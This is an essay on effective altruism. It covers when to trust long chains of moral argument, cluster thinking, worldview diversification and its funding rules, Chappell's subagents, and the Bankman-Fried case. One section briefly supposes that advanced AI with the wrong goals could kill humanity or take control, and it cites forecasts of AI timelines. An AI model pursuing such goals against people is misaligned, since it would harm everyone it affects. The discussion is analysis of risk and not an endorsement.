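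Alexander rejects it anyway. If pressed for a theory, he would say that creating people whose lives are good but below average is neutral or slightly bad. But he isn't sure he wants to "play the philosophy game" at all. He would change his principles if someone proved that they required him to let seagulls peck out his eyes. If every set of principles leads to something terrible when extended to infinity, he won't extend any of them that far. And he would refuse the first in a series of 28 apparent improvements if the last one led to the seagulls.

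He admits that this is "anti-intellectual", but it is more defensible than he makes it sound. If you are 97% sure of each of the 28 steps, and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are sound is about 43%. So you can believe that each step is very probably right and still think the final world is probably worse than the first, without knowing which step is wrong. But anyone can use the same reasoning to reject a conclusion they dislike, even if it is true.

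### Capping the weight of an argument

Doubting each step of a long argument can greatly reduce confidence in its conclusion but still leave an enormous expected value. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being sound, the whole argument has about a 35% chance of being sound. If 10^40 lives are at stake, the expected value is still 3.5 × 10^39 lives. It would take about 874 such steps to reduce it to one life.

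Alexander's Bayesian defence has the same weakness. He would keep whatever probability he started with, and if that was one in a billion, the prize is still worth 10^31 lives in expectation. What protects him is his refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. That amounts to a probability of zero, which the Bayesian rule doesn't give him. Distrust is therefore effective only if it also limits how much one argument can count, however much it promises. (A starting probability that shrinks as fast as the prize grows would do the same job, but you would need a reason to choose it.)

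Holden Karnofsky proposed a limit of this kind in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each number in it and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weights the conclusion from each by its robustness, which is roughly the chance that it would hold up after more information and thought.

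His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help humanity settle space. The sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice, to allow for optimistic evidence and for possible incompetence, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, and counting the people who might live on other planets easily produces a ratio that large. The cluster thinker treats this calculation as only one point in the space charity's favour. The vaccine charity is the better organisation, and expert opinion and the track record of similar charities also favour it, so the cluster thinker chooses the vaccines. Likewise, the cluster thinker gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty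 no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

GiveWell gives several reasons to expect better decisions from a fixed limit on how much any one argument can count. A long calculation can fail because it omits a single factor, and omissions usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. Successful forecasters combine several models, and if one differs from the rest by a factor of 10^10, they suspect a coding error. The most persuasive reason is that people can't reliably correct for their own impaired judgment. A drunk person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height could try to correct for being drunk, but he would be drunk while estimating the correction. The limit is safer than a larger discount because it doesn't depend on his estimate. Karnofsky also wants more robust arguments for stranger actions, and even more robust ones for actions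 that do obvious harm. Chappell takes a similar view of plausible arguments for breaking moral rules.

Cluster thinking limits an argument's weight only when the model behind it is in doubt. When people understand the probabilities well, it agrees with sequence thinking. It is therefore no help with Hurka's button, because the example fixes the odds at 51 to 49. It also resembles the timidity that Wilkinson criticised, since once a shaky argument has reached its maximum weight, a prize a thousand times larger makes no difference. Karnofsky can reply that he is offering a working method for people who make mistakes, and he says that neither style matches the ideal way to combine beliefs. But he concedes that he hasn't defined robustness precisely, so someone who dislikes a conclusion can decide that the argument for it is fragile.

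### Arguments this would have dismissed

Karnofsky reports that several ideas he now considers extremely important at first looked to him like naive chains of logic, and he resisted them. The ideas were that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, that letting workers move between countries could bring large gains, and that longtermists are right about which global catastrophes are most worrying.

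Abolition is a more serious example. According to Alexander's summary of MacAskill's history, there was little opposition to slavery in the New World before 1700, and the first known abolitionist was Benjamin Lay, a Quaker with dwarfism who lived in a cave. Lay convinced some other Quakers, who convinced some of the British and Americans. Anyone who judged strange moral claims by common sense would have dismissed Lay. Alexander isn't sure that slavery would have lasted much longer without the abolitionists, but that doesn't settle whether Lay's neighbours should have listened to him.

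There are cases on the other side too. A law student who commented on Alexander's repost had researched eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student couldn't tell whether Butler dissented because of his Catholicism, his bad temper or luck.

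Examples like these can't show which mistake is more common. The strange ideas that turned out to be right became common sense, so everyone remembers them, while most of the others have been forgotten. A list of vindicated ideas proves that distrust does some harm, but gives little indication of how much.

Karnofsky uses sequence thinking to find and examine ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He believes the world needs more sequence thinking because most people stick far too closely to what is normal, though he thinks effective altruists often don't stick to it closely enough. He changed his mind about the ideas he had resisted when he learned how much research lay behind them. GiveWell accordingly advises people who want to persuade a cluster thinker to make the argument less uncertain, ideally with support from unrelated directions, instead of repeating that nobody has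 found a mistake. The case for aid to poor countries improved in this way, for instance through aid agencies' record in eradicating smallpox. It is hard to think of comparable support for the simulation argument.

### Other reasons to stop, and ways back

Wiblin's reason for stopping was close to this. In the 2021 interview he told Cotra that the simulation argument felt slippery and that he couldn't tell where to begin with it, whereas the astronomical waste argument had given him something to do. Weirdness didn't put him off, since he was "into plenty of weird stuff", and he would take the simulation argument seriously if somebody smarter worked out what it implied for his life. In the train metaphor, he gets off at the same stop as someone who thinks the next conclusion sounds mad, although one good paper might persuade him to continue.

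Carlsmith objects to both "crazy" and "train". He told Wiblin and colleagues that he prefers a colleague's metaphor of a wilderness, which is unfamiliar and where you can get lost and your tools may break. He wants to feel that he really understands a strange argument before he lets it redirect his life or his money. He thinks unfamiliar subjects need more care than familiar ones, but he has noticed that otherwise rigorous people feel free to make things up once the conversation turns to simulations.

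He has some sympathy for epistemic learned helplessness. If you believe whatever the last smart and confident person told you, it is reasonable to stop treating being convinced as evidence, though experts and common sense can be wrong as well. He keeps track of which arguments he has studied enough for his opinion to be informative. He used to find the simulation argument interesting but assumed there were objections he hadn't heard. He has since written a paper on it, and he believes he would have come across any really obvious hole. Studying the subject has made him better at telling good arguments about it from bad ones, so in Bayesian terms his being convinced is now some evidence that an argument is sound. He adds that other people shouldn't necessarily trust him about it.

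Even then, Carlsmith doesn't think the argument should upend anyone's plans. He asks whether we can do anything better about it than leave the question to future people, who may be much wiser. The resulting priority, which he calls "wisdom longtermism", is to reach a civilisation wise and capable enough to handle such puzzles. In practice it supports much the same work on existential risk as ordinary longtermism. He admits that it isn't safe either, because our descendants might discover too late that we should have done something else.

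The forum post that added return trains to the metaphor raises a more cheerful objection, that nobody has found crazy town, even though some people have stayed on the train at full speed. It also observes that experienced effective altruists tend to ride further, and that the more distant stops have been filling up. This may be because they have learned something, or because any idea sounds less strange after years among people who believe it.

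One commenter on the post had followed utilitarianism to the conclusion that the best possible future was one in which an AI filled the universe with tiny minds in constant bliss, and that he should devote his life to making this more likely. Then he noticed that he kept putting it off, and when he asked himself why, he realised that the prospect made him sad. He decided that utilitarianism had been a map of his values, accurate in most places but wrong in this one. He still has no rule for deciding which moral feelings to trust and which to dismiss as biases, and says the choice seems arbitrary to him. He also says he had kept following the argument partly because he liked being a contrarian.

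### Whether concern about AI is on this line

Alexander argues that a person who gets off the train before longtermism can still worry that advanced AI will kill everyone or take control, a danger many longtermists work on. He tells readers under about 50, in words he calls deliberately inflammatory, that AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". He thinks it is odd to begin the case for concern with the moral value of people in the year 30,000.

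A calculation that leaves out future people shows what he means. About 8 billion people are alive. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the chance that AI kills them all by 0.01 percentage points. It saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is less than the $2,000 that Wilkinson assumes in an example for preventing a death from malaria. If the programme is only a tenth as effective, the cost per life rises to $12,500 and malaria is the better choice. The two cost the same per life if the programme lowers the risk by about 0.006 percentage points. Nobody knows how much $1 billion would lower the risk, but disagreement about that is an ordinary disagreement about whether a project works.

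Under longtermism, a much smaller reduction in existential risk is enough to justify the spending. If we count 10^40 future lives, the same $1 billion matches malaria prevention by lowering the risk by 5 parts in 10^35. The forecaster Eli Lifland therefore replied to Alexander that you need longtermism to reliably put existential risk first. Alexander wasn't convinced, because Lifland's own analysis without longtermism still ranked AI risk as the most cost-effective cause, with only animal welfare close behind.

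The calculation also depends on the danger arriving while the people it counts are alive. In the 2021 interview, Cotra's median date for AI that transforms the world was between 2050 and 2060. In late 2025, she told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely by computer in the early 2030s. The milestones differ slightly, but she expected AI-controlled robots that could build more chips and robots to follow quickly, perhaps within a year or two. Someone who is 45 now would be in their seventies under the first forecast and about 50 under the second.

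Many people still distrust the argument for such rapid change. Cotra describes economists and others who can't always point to a mistake in it but reject it because somebody could have told the same story about television or computers, and growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year. This is epistemic learned helplessness applied to AI. Their opponents also appeal to history, but they look back over 10,000 years, during which growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and conclude that acceleration is normal. Estimates of how much AI will add to growth at its peak range from 0.3 percentage points to more than 1,000% a year, so a rule of staying close to normal gives very different answers depending on which period you take as normal.

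People can check this argument's predictions within a few years, unlike those of the argument about simulations. Cotra wants AI companies to publish their best internal test results every three months, whether or not they have released a product. She also wants to know what share of their code changes is written and reviewed by AI with little human involvement.

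## Dividing resources among worldviews

Someone who can neither fully trust a strange argument nor dismiss it can act on it with part of their money. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained Open Philanthropy's policy of putting substantial resources behind each worldview that its staff found highly plausible, even if one of them looked best in expectation. Cotra applied the idea to her own train metaphor, saying she didn't want to ride to crazy town "with all of your capital" but would commit some of it.

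### The case for spreading the money

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that malaria nets prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it counts for 1%, and no good at all if hens don't matter. The two do equal good only if a hen's year is worth about a ten-thousandth of a person's, which would be quite a coincidence. So one option is probably far better than the other, and a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should bet everything on their best guess. Karnofsky accepted that a foundation can take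 such a bet, since doing no good has no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

One of Karnofsky's replies was that returns diminish. He guessed that in a field like farm animal welfare, beyond a certain point, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting everything into the best one then yields 10 units, while spreading the money evenly yields 14. The advantage of spreading disappears once the best worldview is nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky conceded that the argument fails if one is better by orders of magnitude. He thought the plausible worldviews were all roughly comparable, a judgement he linked to cluster thinking.

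He also had an argument that doesn't need a common scale. People with different values who know that one of them will become rich, but not which one, might agree that the rich one will fund everybody's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On the figures above, if you become rich and keep only a tenth of the money for your own cause, you lose half of what you could have achieved there. If somebody else becomes rich, you gain a great deal.

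Karnofsky also gave practical reasons for diversifying. A foundation with experienced staff in several fields can move quickly if it changes its mind, and its advice is useful to more donors. If it makes long-shot bets in ten fields and none succeeds, that is some evidence that it is choosing badly. These benefits mostly apply to big organisations, and he didn't think diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

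### Stakes or credence

The policy leaves open how much each worldview should get. Cotra described three rules and favoured a mixture of them. One gives all the money to the worldview with the most at stake. Another gives each worldview a share equal to your credence in it (how likely you think it is to be right). The third uses what she called fairness agreements.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between two worldviews. The funder has 99% credence in a near-termist view, on which a dollar spent on its causes does one unit of good, and 1% in a longtermist view, on which a dollar does 1,000 units. Suppose also that money does no good if the worldview behind it is wrong.

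| Rule | Longtermist causes | Near-termist causes | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the highest stakes | $100 million | $0 | 1,000 million units |
| Shares by credence | $1 million | $99 million | 108 million units |

Dividing by credence gives up 89% of the expected good but avoids a 99% chance of achieving nothing. It also completely prevents swamping, because the longtermist share would be $1 million whether the claimed stakes were 1,000 or 10^30 times higher. The drawback is that the share wouldn't change even if someone discovered that far more really was at stake.

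A less obvious problem with following the stakes is that the result can depend on the unit you use to measure value, even when your beliefs stay the same. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) illustrates this with chickens. Suppose you give 10% credence to a view on which a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and 90% to a view on which chickens count for nothing. If you measure everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a human on average, which is enough to send a great deal of money to chickens. If you measure everything in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and humans get the money. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

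### Fairness agreements

Cotra's third rule treats the worldviews as people who each receive a third of the money before they learn any relevant facts. They can make deals about what to do once they know more. Suppose they then learn that humanity is extremely safe and the biggest danger is a one-in-10-million chance of a fatal asteroid. The longtermist would have agreed in advance to give up money in such a safe world in exchange for extra money in a dangerous one, so it seems unfair for them to keep a full third. In Wiblin's example, the person who cares about animals finds there are no animals in the world and gives their share to the person who cares about humans.

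Cotra saw a simple version of this in Karnofsky's principle of funding "outlier opportunities". In his example, a dollar spent helping hens does as much good as five extra years of healthy human life, while the usual charities for people spend $500 to provide one such year. Then somebody finds a treatment that provides two years per dollar. The treatment does less than half as much good per dollar as helping hens, but a thousand times more than any other available way of helping people, and Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

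To say that an opportunity is surprisingly good, you need to know what people should have expected, and Cotra found no natural date at which to fix those expectations. One possibility was the start of the Industrial Revolution, which would mean asking whether factory farming has produced more suffering than someone would have predicted then. She also considered the 1800s, when philanthropy became a real force. With that starting point, a donor focused on poverty might have preferred to spend more in the 1960s and leave more of today's money to the other worldviews. Her favourite starting point was what the staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected in about 2010. If they were surprised by how easy it was to help chickens, chickens should get more money. Wiblin wondered why those particular people's views should set the baseline.

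The problem gets worse for longtermists if the worldviews are imagined making their agreement at the beginning of the universe. Before knowing how many stars there would be, a longtermist would trade away nearly all their influence in smaller universes to have as much as possible in the largest one. Our universe has a great many stars but could have had infinitely many, so the reasoning that makes a huge future so important would leave longtermists with almost no claim on the money in the only universe they can affect. Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money through fairness agreements, and only part of that quarter on the basis of this extreme version.

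Someone also has to decide which worldviews to include. Open Philanthropy excluded the idea that charity begins at home. Cotra could imagine including economic growth, but thought that improving civic institutions probably should not be included. Wiblin pointed out that without some filter, a worldview on which helping a single person was a fantastic success would seem to be doing very well by its own standards.

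By 2021 the foundation was moving towards a less theoretical system, with perhaps 10 or 20 buckets of money instead of three. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each bucket in its own units, such as years of healthy life per dollar. They would also ask how strange the work seemed, how soon they would learn whether it was succeeding, and how easily they could be deluding themselves. Expanding vaccine manufacturing does well on these questions. Paying unproven people to study machine learning so that they can work on AI safety does worse, because there are few established experts to check the plan. Bunkers for surviving a biological or nuclear disaster may provide even less feedback. The foundation was willing to fund these stranger projects, but wanted higher estimated returns from them.

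This is hard to justify rigorously. Wiblin made that point to Alexander Berger, who now runs the foundation, in an exchange quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*. Berger answered that he trusted philosophy "a little bit less", so he didn't think a lack of philosophical rigour was a devastating objection.

### Chappell's subagents

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tries to supply a justification in an essay published on 30 June 2026. He wants to avoid being either an "easy dupe", who accepts every argument they can't refute and so is at the mercy of anyone who argues better, or a "dogmatist", who defers to common sense, which once accepted slavery.

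He begins by separating what people believe from what they do. When he teaches topics like meat-eating and charitable giving, students reason badly because they feel they have to defend their current behaviour. He would prefer them to say that they don't do as much as they should, and that doing more is on their "moral to-do list". People who are free not to act on a conclusion can consider it honestly. A commenter noted that Descartes had also kept his conduct fixed while he examined what he could know. But the commenter thought that everyone must eventually resolve the tension between belief and conduct.

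Chappell proposes deciding how to act by imagining that you delegate to several subagents, each guided by one worldview and given resources roughly in proportion to that worldview's credibility. One looks out for shrimp, another for the long-term future, and another for reliable ways to improve human lives today. Each subagent follows its own moral theory in using its share, and no single theory determines how you use everything. If you become convinced that shrimp matter enormously, the shrimp subagent gets more money and the others continue their work. Chappell allows that ideal reasoners might do better by maximising across all their theories at once, but he thinks this is too risky for humans. He doesn't object to an individual giving everything to shrimp, because society neglects them and such a person makes its overall portfolio more balanced.

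He also disputes that supporting unusual causes requires unusual philosophical commitments. Anyone moderately open-minded will give longtermism or shrimp welfare some chance of being right, and so much is at stake that even a modest chance is a strong reason to help. Giving nothing requires overwhelming confidence that these views are wrong. In the example above, credence in the longtermist view would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% before its expected stakes matched its rival's.

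This is a good argument against giving nothing, but Chappell uses the size of the stakes to justify including a worldview, then ignores it when he sets the worldview's share. If the stakes justify going from nothing to 1%, it is unclear why they don't also justify going from 1% to 50%. He answers that human calculations are too unreliable to be trusted with everything, and that including a worldview by mistake wastes only its small share. That supports limiting each share but doesn't determine the limit. He also says that a speculative claim must be genuinely credible to qualify, and that no algorithm can settle which claims are. Deciding where to get off the train then means deciding which worldviews get a subagent, which still depends on judgement.

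### Rules against extremism

Dividing the money doesn't stop a subagent from stealing more. To rule out theft, Chappell rejects naive instrumentalism, the practice of breaking ordinary moral rules whenever you calculate that the result will be better. He thinks these calculations are usually wrong, often because the person wants a particular answer, and that nobody can tell when their own calculation is the exception.

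Even someone with good judgment should hesitate to break a rule when real exceptions are rare. Suppose breaking a rule is tempting in 1,000 situations but would really help in only one. A person who always recognises the real exception and misjudges 5% of the other cases will think they have found about 51 exceptions, and will be wrong about 50 of them.

Chappell's test is whether common sense would accept the exception, as it accepts lying to a murderer about where the victim is. Common sense may contain information that is hard to state, and it also predicts how other people will react. He takes it as a warning if an action seems atrocious, but he doesn't think a cause is bad just because it sounds weird. He would let speculative arguments for helping neglected groups influence what we do, but would confine arguments for theft, assassination or gambling with the world's existence to the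 philosophy seminar.

His example of what to avoid is a prominent longtermist who endorsed double-or-nothing bets on the world's existence, at the odds of Hurka's button, and later gambled with his customers' deposits. This is plainly Bankman-Fried, although he defended playing on without giving Cowen a straightforward yes. In the Conversations with Tyler transcript, Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to total welfare. When Cowen asked which implications of utilitarianism he couldn't accept, he declined to name a limit and talked about the difficulties of infinity.

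The judge in Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud case made the same connection in March 2024. Judge Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth, according to a post reproduced in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had known that his trading firm, Alameda, was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. Confino's *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (2024) reports that he was sentenced to 25 years. Before his exchange collapsed, he had been the largest single source of committed funding for effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours. The organization had presented him as a role model and withdrew its endorsement in November 2022.

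An answer to a thought experiment doesn't prove why someone committed fraud, so the case is only suggestive. It also exposes a difficulty for Chappell, because his rule restrains only people who believe it. He accepts this. He wants people to believe sincerely that using bad means defeats good ends, as firmly as they believe that liberal democracy is better than dictatorship. He doesn't think an ethics of duties would be safer, since most modern versions allow people to break rules when enough is at stake, which is the situation that worries him. He applies the point to people who say that calling AI an existential risk incites violence against the heads of AI companies, replying that the stakes in politics are high too, and someone can recognise this without supporting assassination.

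### Objections to dividing the money

One commenter on the essay thought Chappell didn't need subagents. The more you spend on a cause, the less each extra dollar achieves, so anyone maximising across all their theories will eventually move on to another cause. Another commenter replied that almost all effective altruist donors give too little to reduce returns noticeably.

Cotra had already given a stronger reply. She agreed that diminishing returns explain why Open Philanthropy funds both biosecurity and AI safety, which are both longtermist causes, and that they might even lead a very rich animal charity to start helping humans. But she argued that they would hardly ever lead a longtermist to fund malaria nets, because the longtermist thinks the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present and can always save the money until a better opportunity appears.

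Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money does twice the good. If returns kept falling at that rate, longtermist spending would have to grow by a factor of about 200 trillion before its last dollar became ten billion times less valuable. Even if the simulation argument reduces the future's advantage to a factor of 1,000, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 20,000 to offset it.

Fixed shares can also waste money by everybody's standards. Suppose the last dollar for animals spares 200 hens this year and 100 next year, while the last dollar for health buys four days of healthy life this year and eight next year. Moving a dollar from health to animals this year, and another from animals to health next year, spares 100 more hens and adds four days of healthy life. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* recommends estimating the relative value of projects in different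 areas and shifting money until the last dollar does equal good everywhere. That would require the common scale that Karnofsky couldn't find. But the two budgets' managers could agree to this swap without one, so the problem is more with rigid budgets than with dividing the money.

Chappell concedes that his shares are somewhat arbitrary, which he calls "a real cost of this approach". He considered giving more to worldviews with higher stakes, but doesn't know whether this can be done without bringing swamping back. When a reader asked how many subagents to have, Chappell suggested dividing them only where principles conflict. He uses three buckets: reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. Humans and animals share the suffering bucket unless you think there is a deep difference between them. If they share it and the money goes wherever it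 prevents the most suffering, animals may get all of it. Whether swamping happens can therefore depend on how you divide the subagents.

McLaughlin objects to a close relative of this proposal, the moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to its credibility and negotiate over what to do. He says that it is little more than a metaphor, and that even the detailed versions can't rank every pair of options. Because they avoid swamping only by giving up universal domain, he regards using one to defend a complete moral theory as "an admission of defeat". This is a serious problem for someone who wants such a theory, but Chappell is offering a way for fallible people to act, and he can divide a budget without ranking every possible world.

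Giving up the complete ranking does matter when a choice can't be divided. A donor can spend 1% of a budget on shrimp, but Hurka's button must be either pressed or left alone. Chappell rules out that gamble separately. For other all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to support a law that one subagent favours and another opposes, the shares alone don't determine what to do.

### What Coefficient Giving does now

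In late 2025 the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, published a new account of its policy, *Worldview Diversification*, which lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. In 2016 Karnofsky gave expected value and diminishing returns as the first reasons for the policy, but the foundation now considers moral pluralism the most compelling one. Its staff think there may be no common scale on which to compare the worldviews, so they generally allocate money according to how credible each one seems overall. They accept that this will fail to maximise impact by any single standard, and they don't claim to have a "precise formula". They still think it can make sense for smaller donors to concentrate on one area.

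Spending has recently grown in several areas at once. The foundation gave more than $1 billion in 2025 and expected to grow by half in each of the next two years, according to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which it later increased. It also announced its largest grant up to that time, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, co-funded with GiveWell. In 2026 Coefficient Giving described a commitment of $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, and said it was also urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity because transformative AI might arrive soon.

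These announcements don't show how much each worldview gets. In 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of all capital for longtermist work and about 10% for straightforward charity. The foundation used to publish an overview of everything it gave in a year, but now features only selected grants on the pages of its individual funds, according to a reply to a 2026 question in *Eric Dalva's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum.
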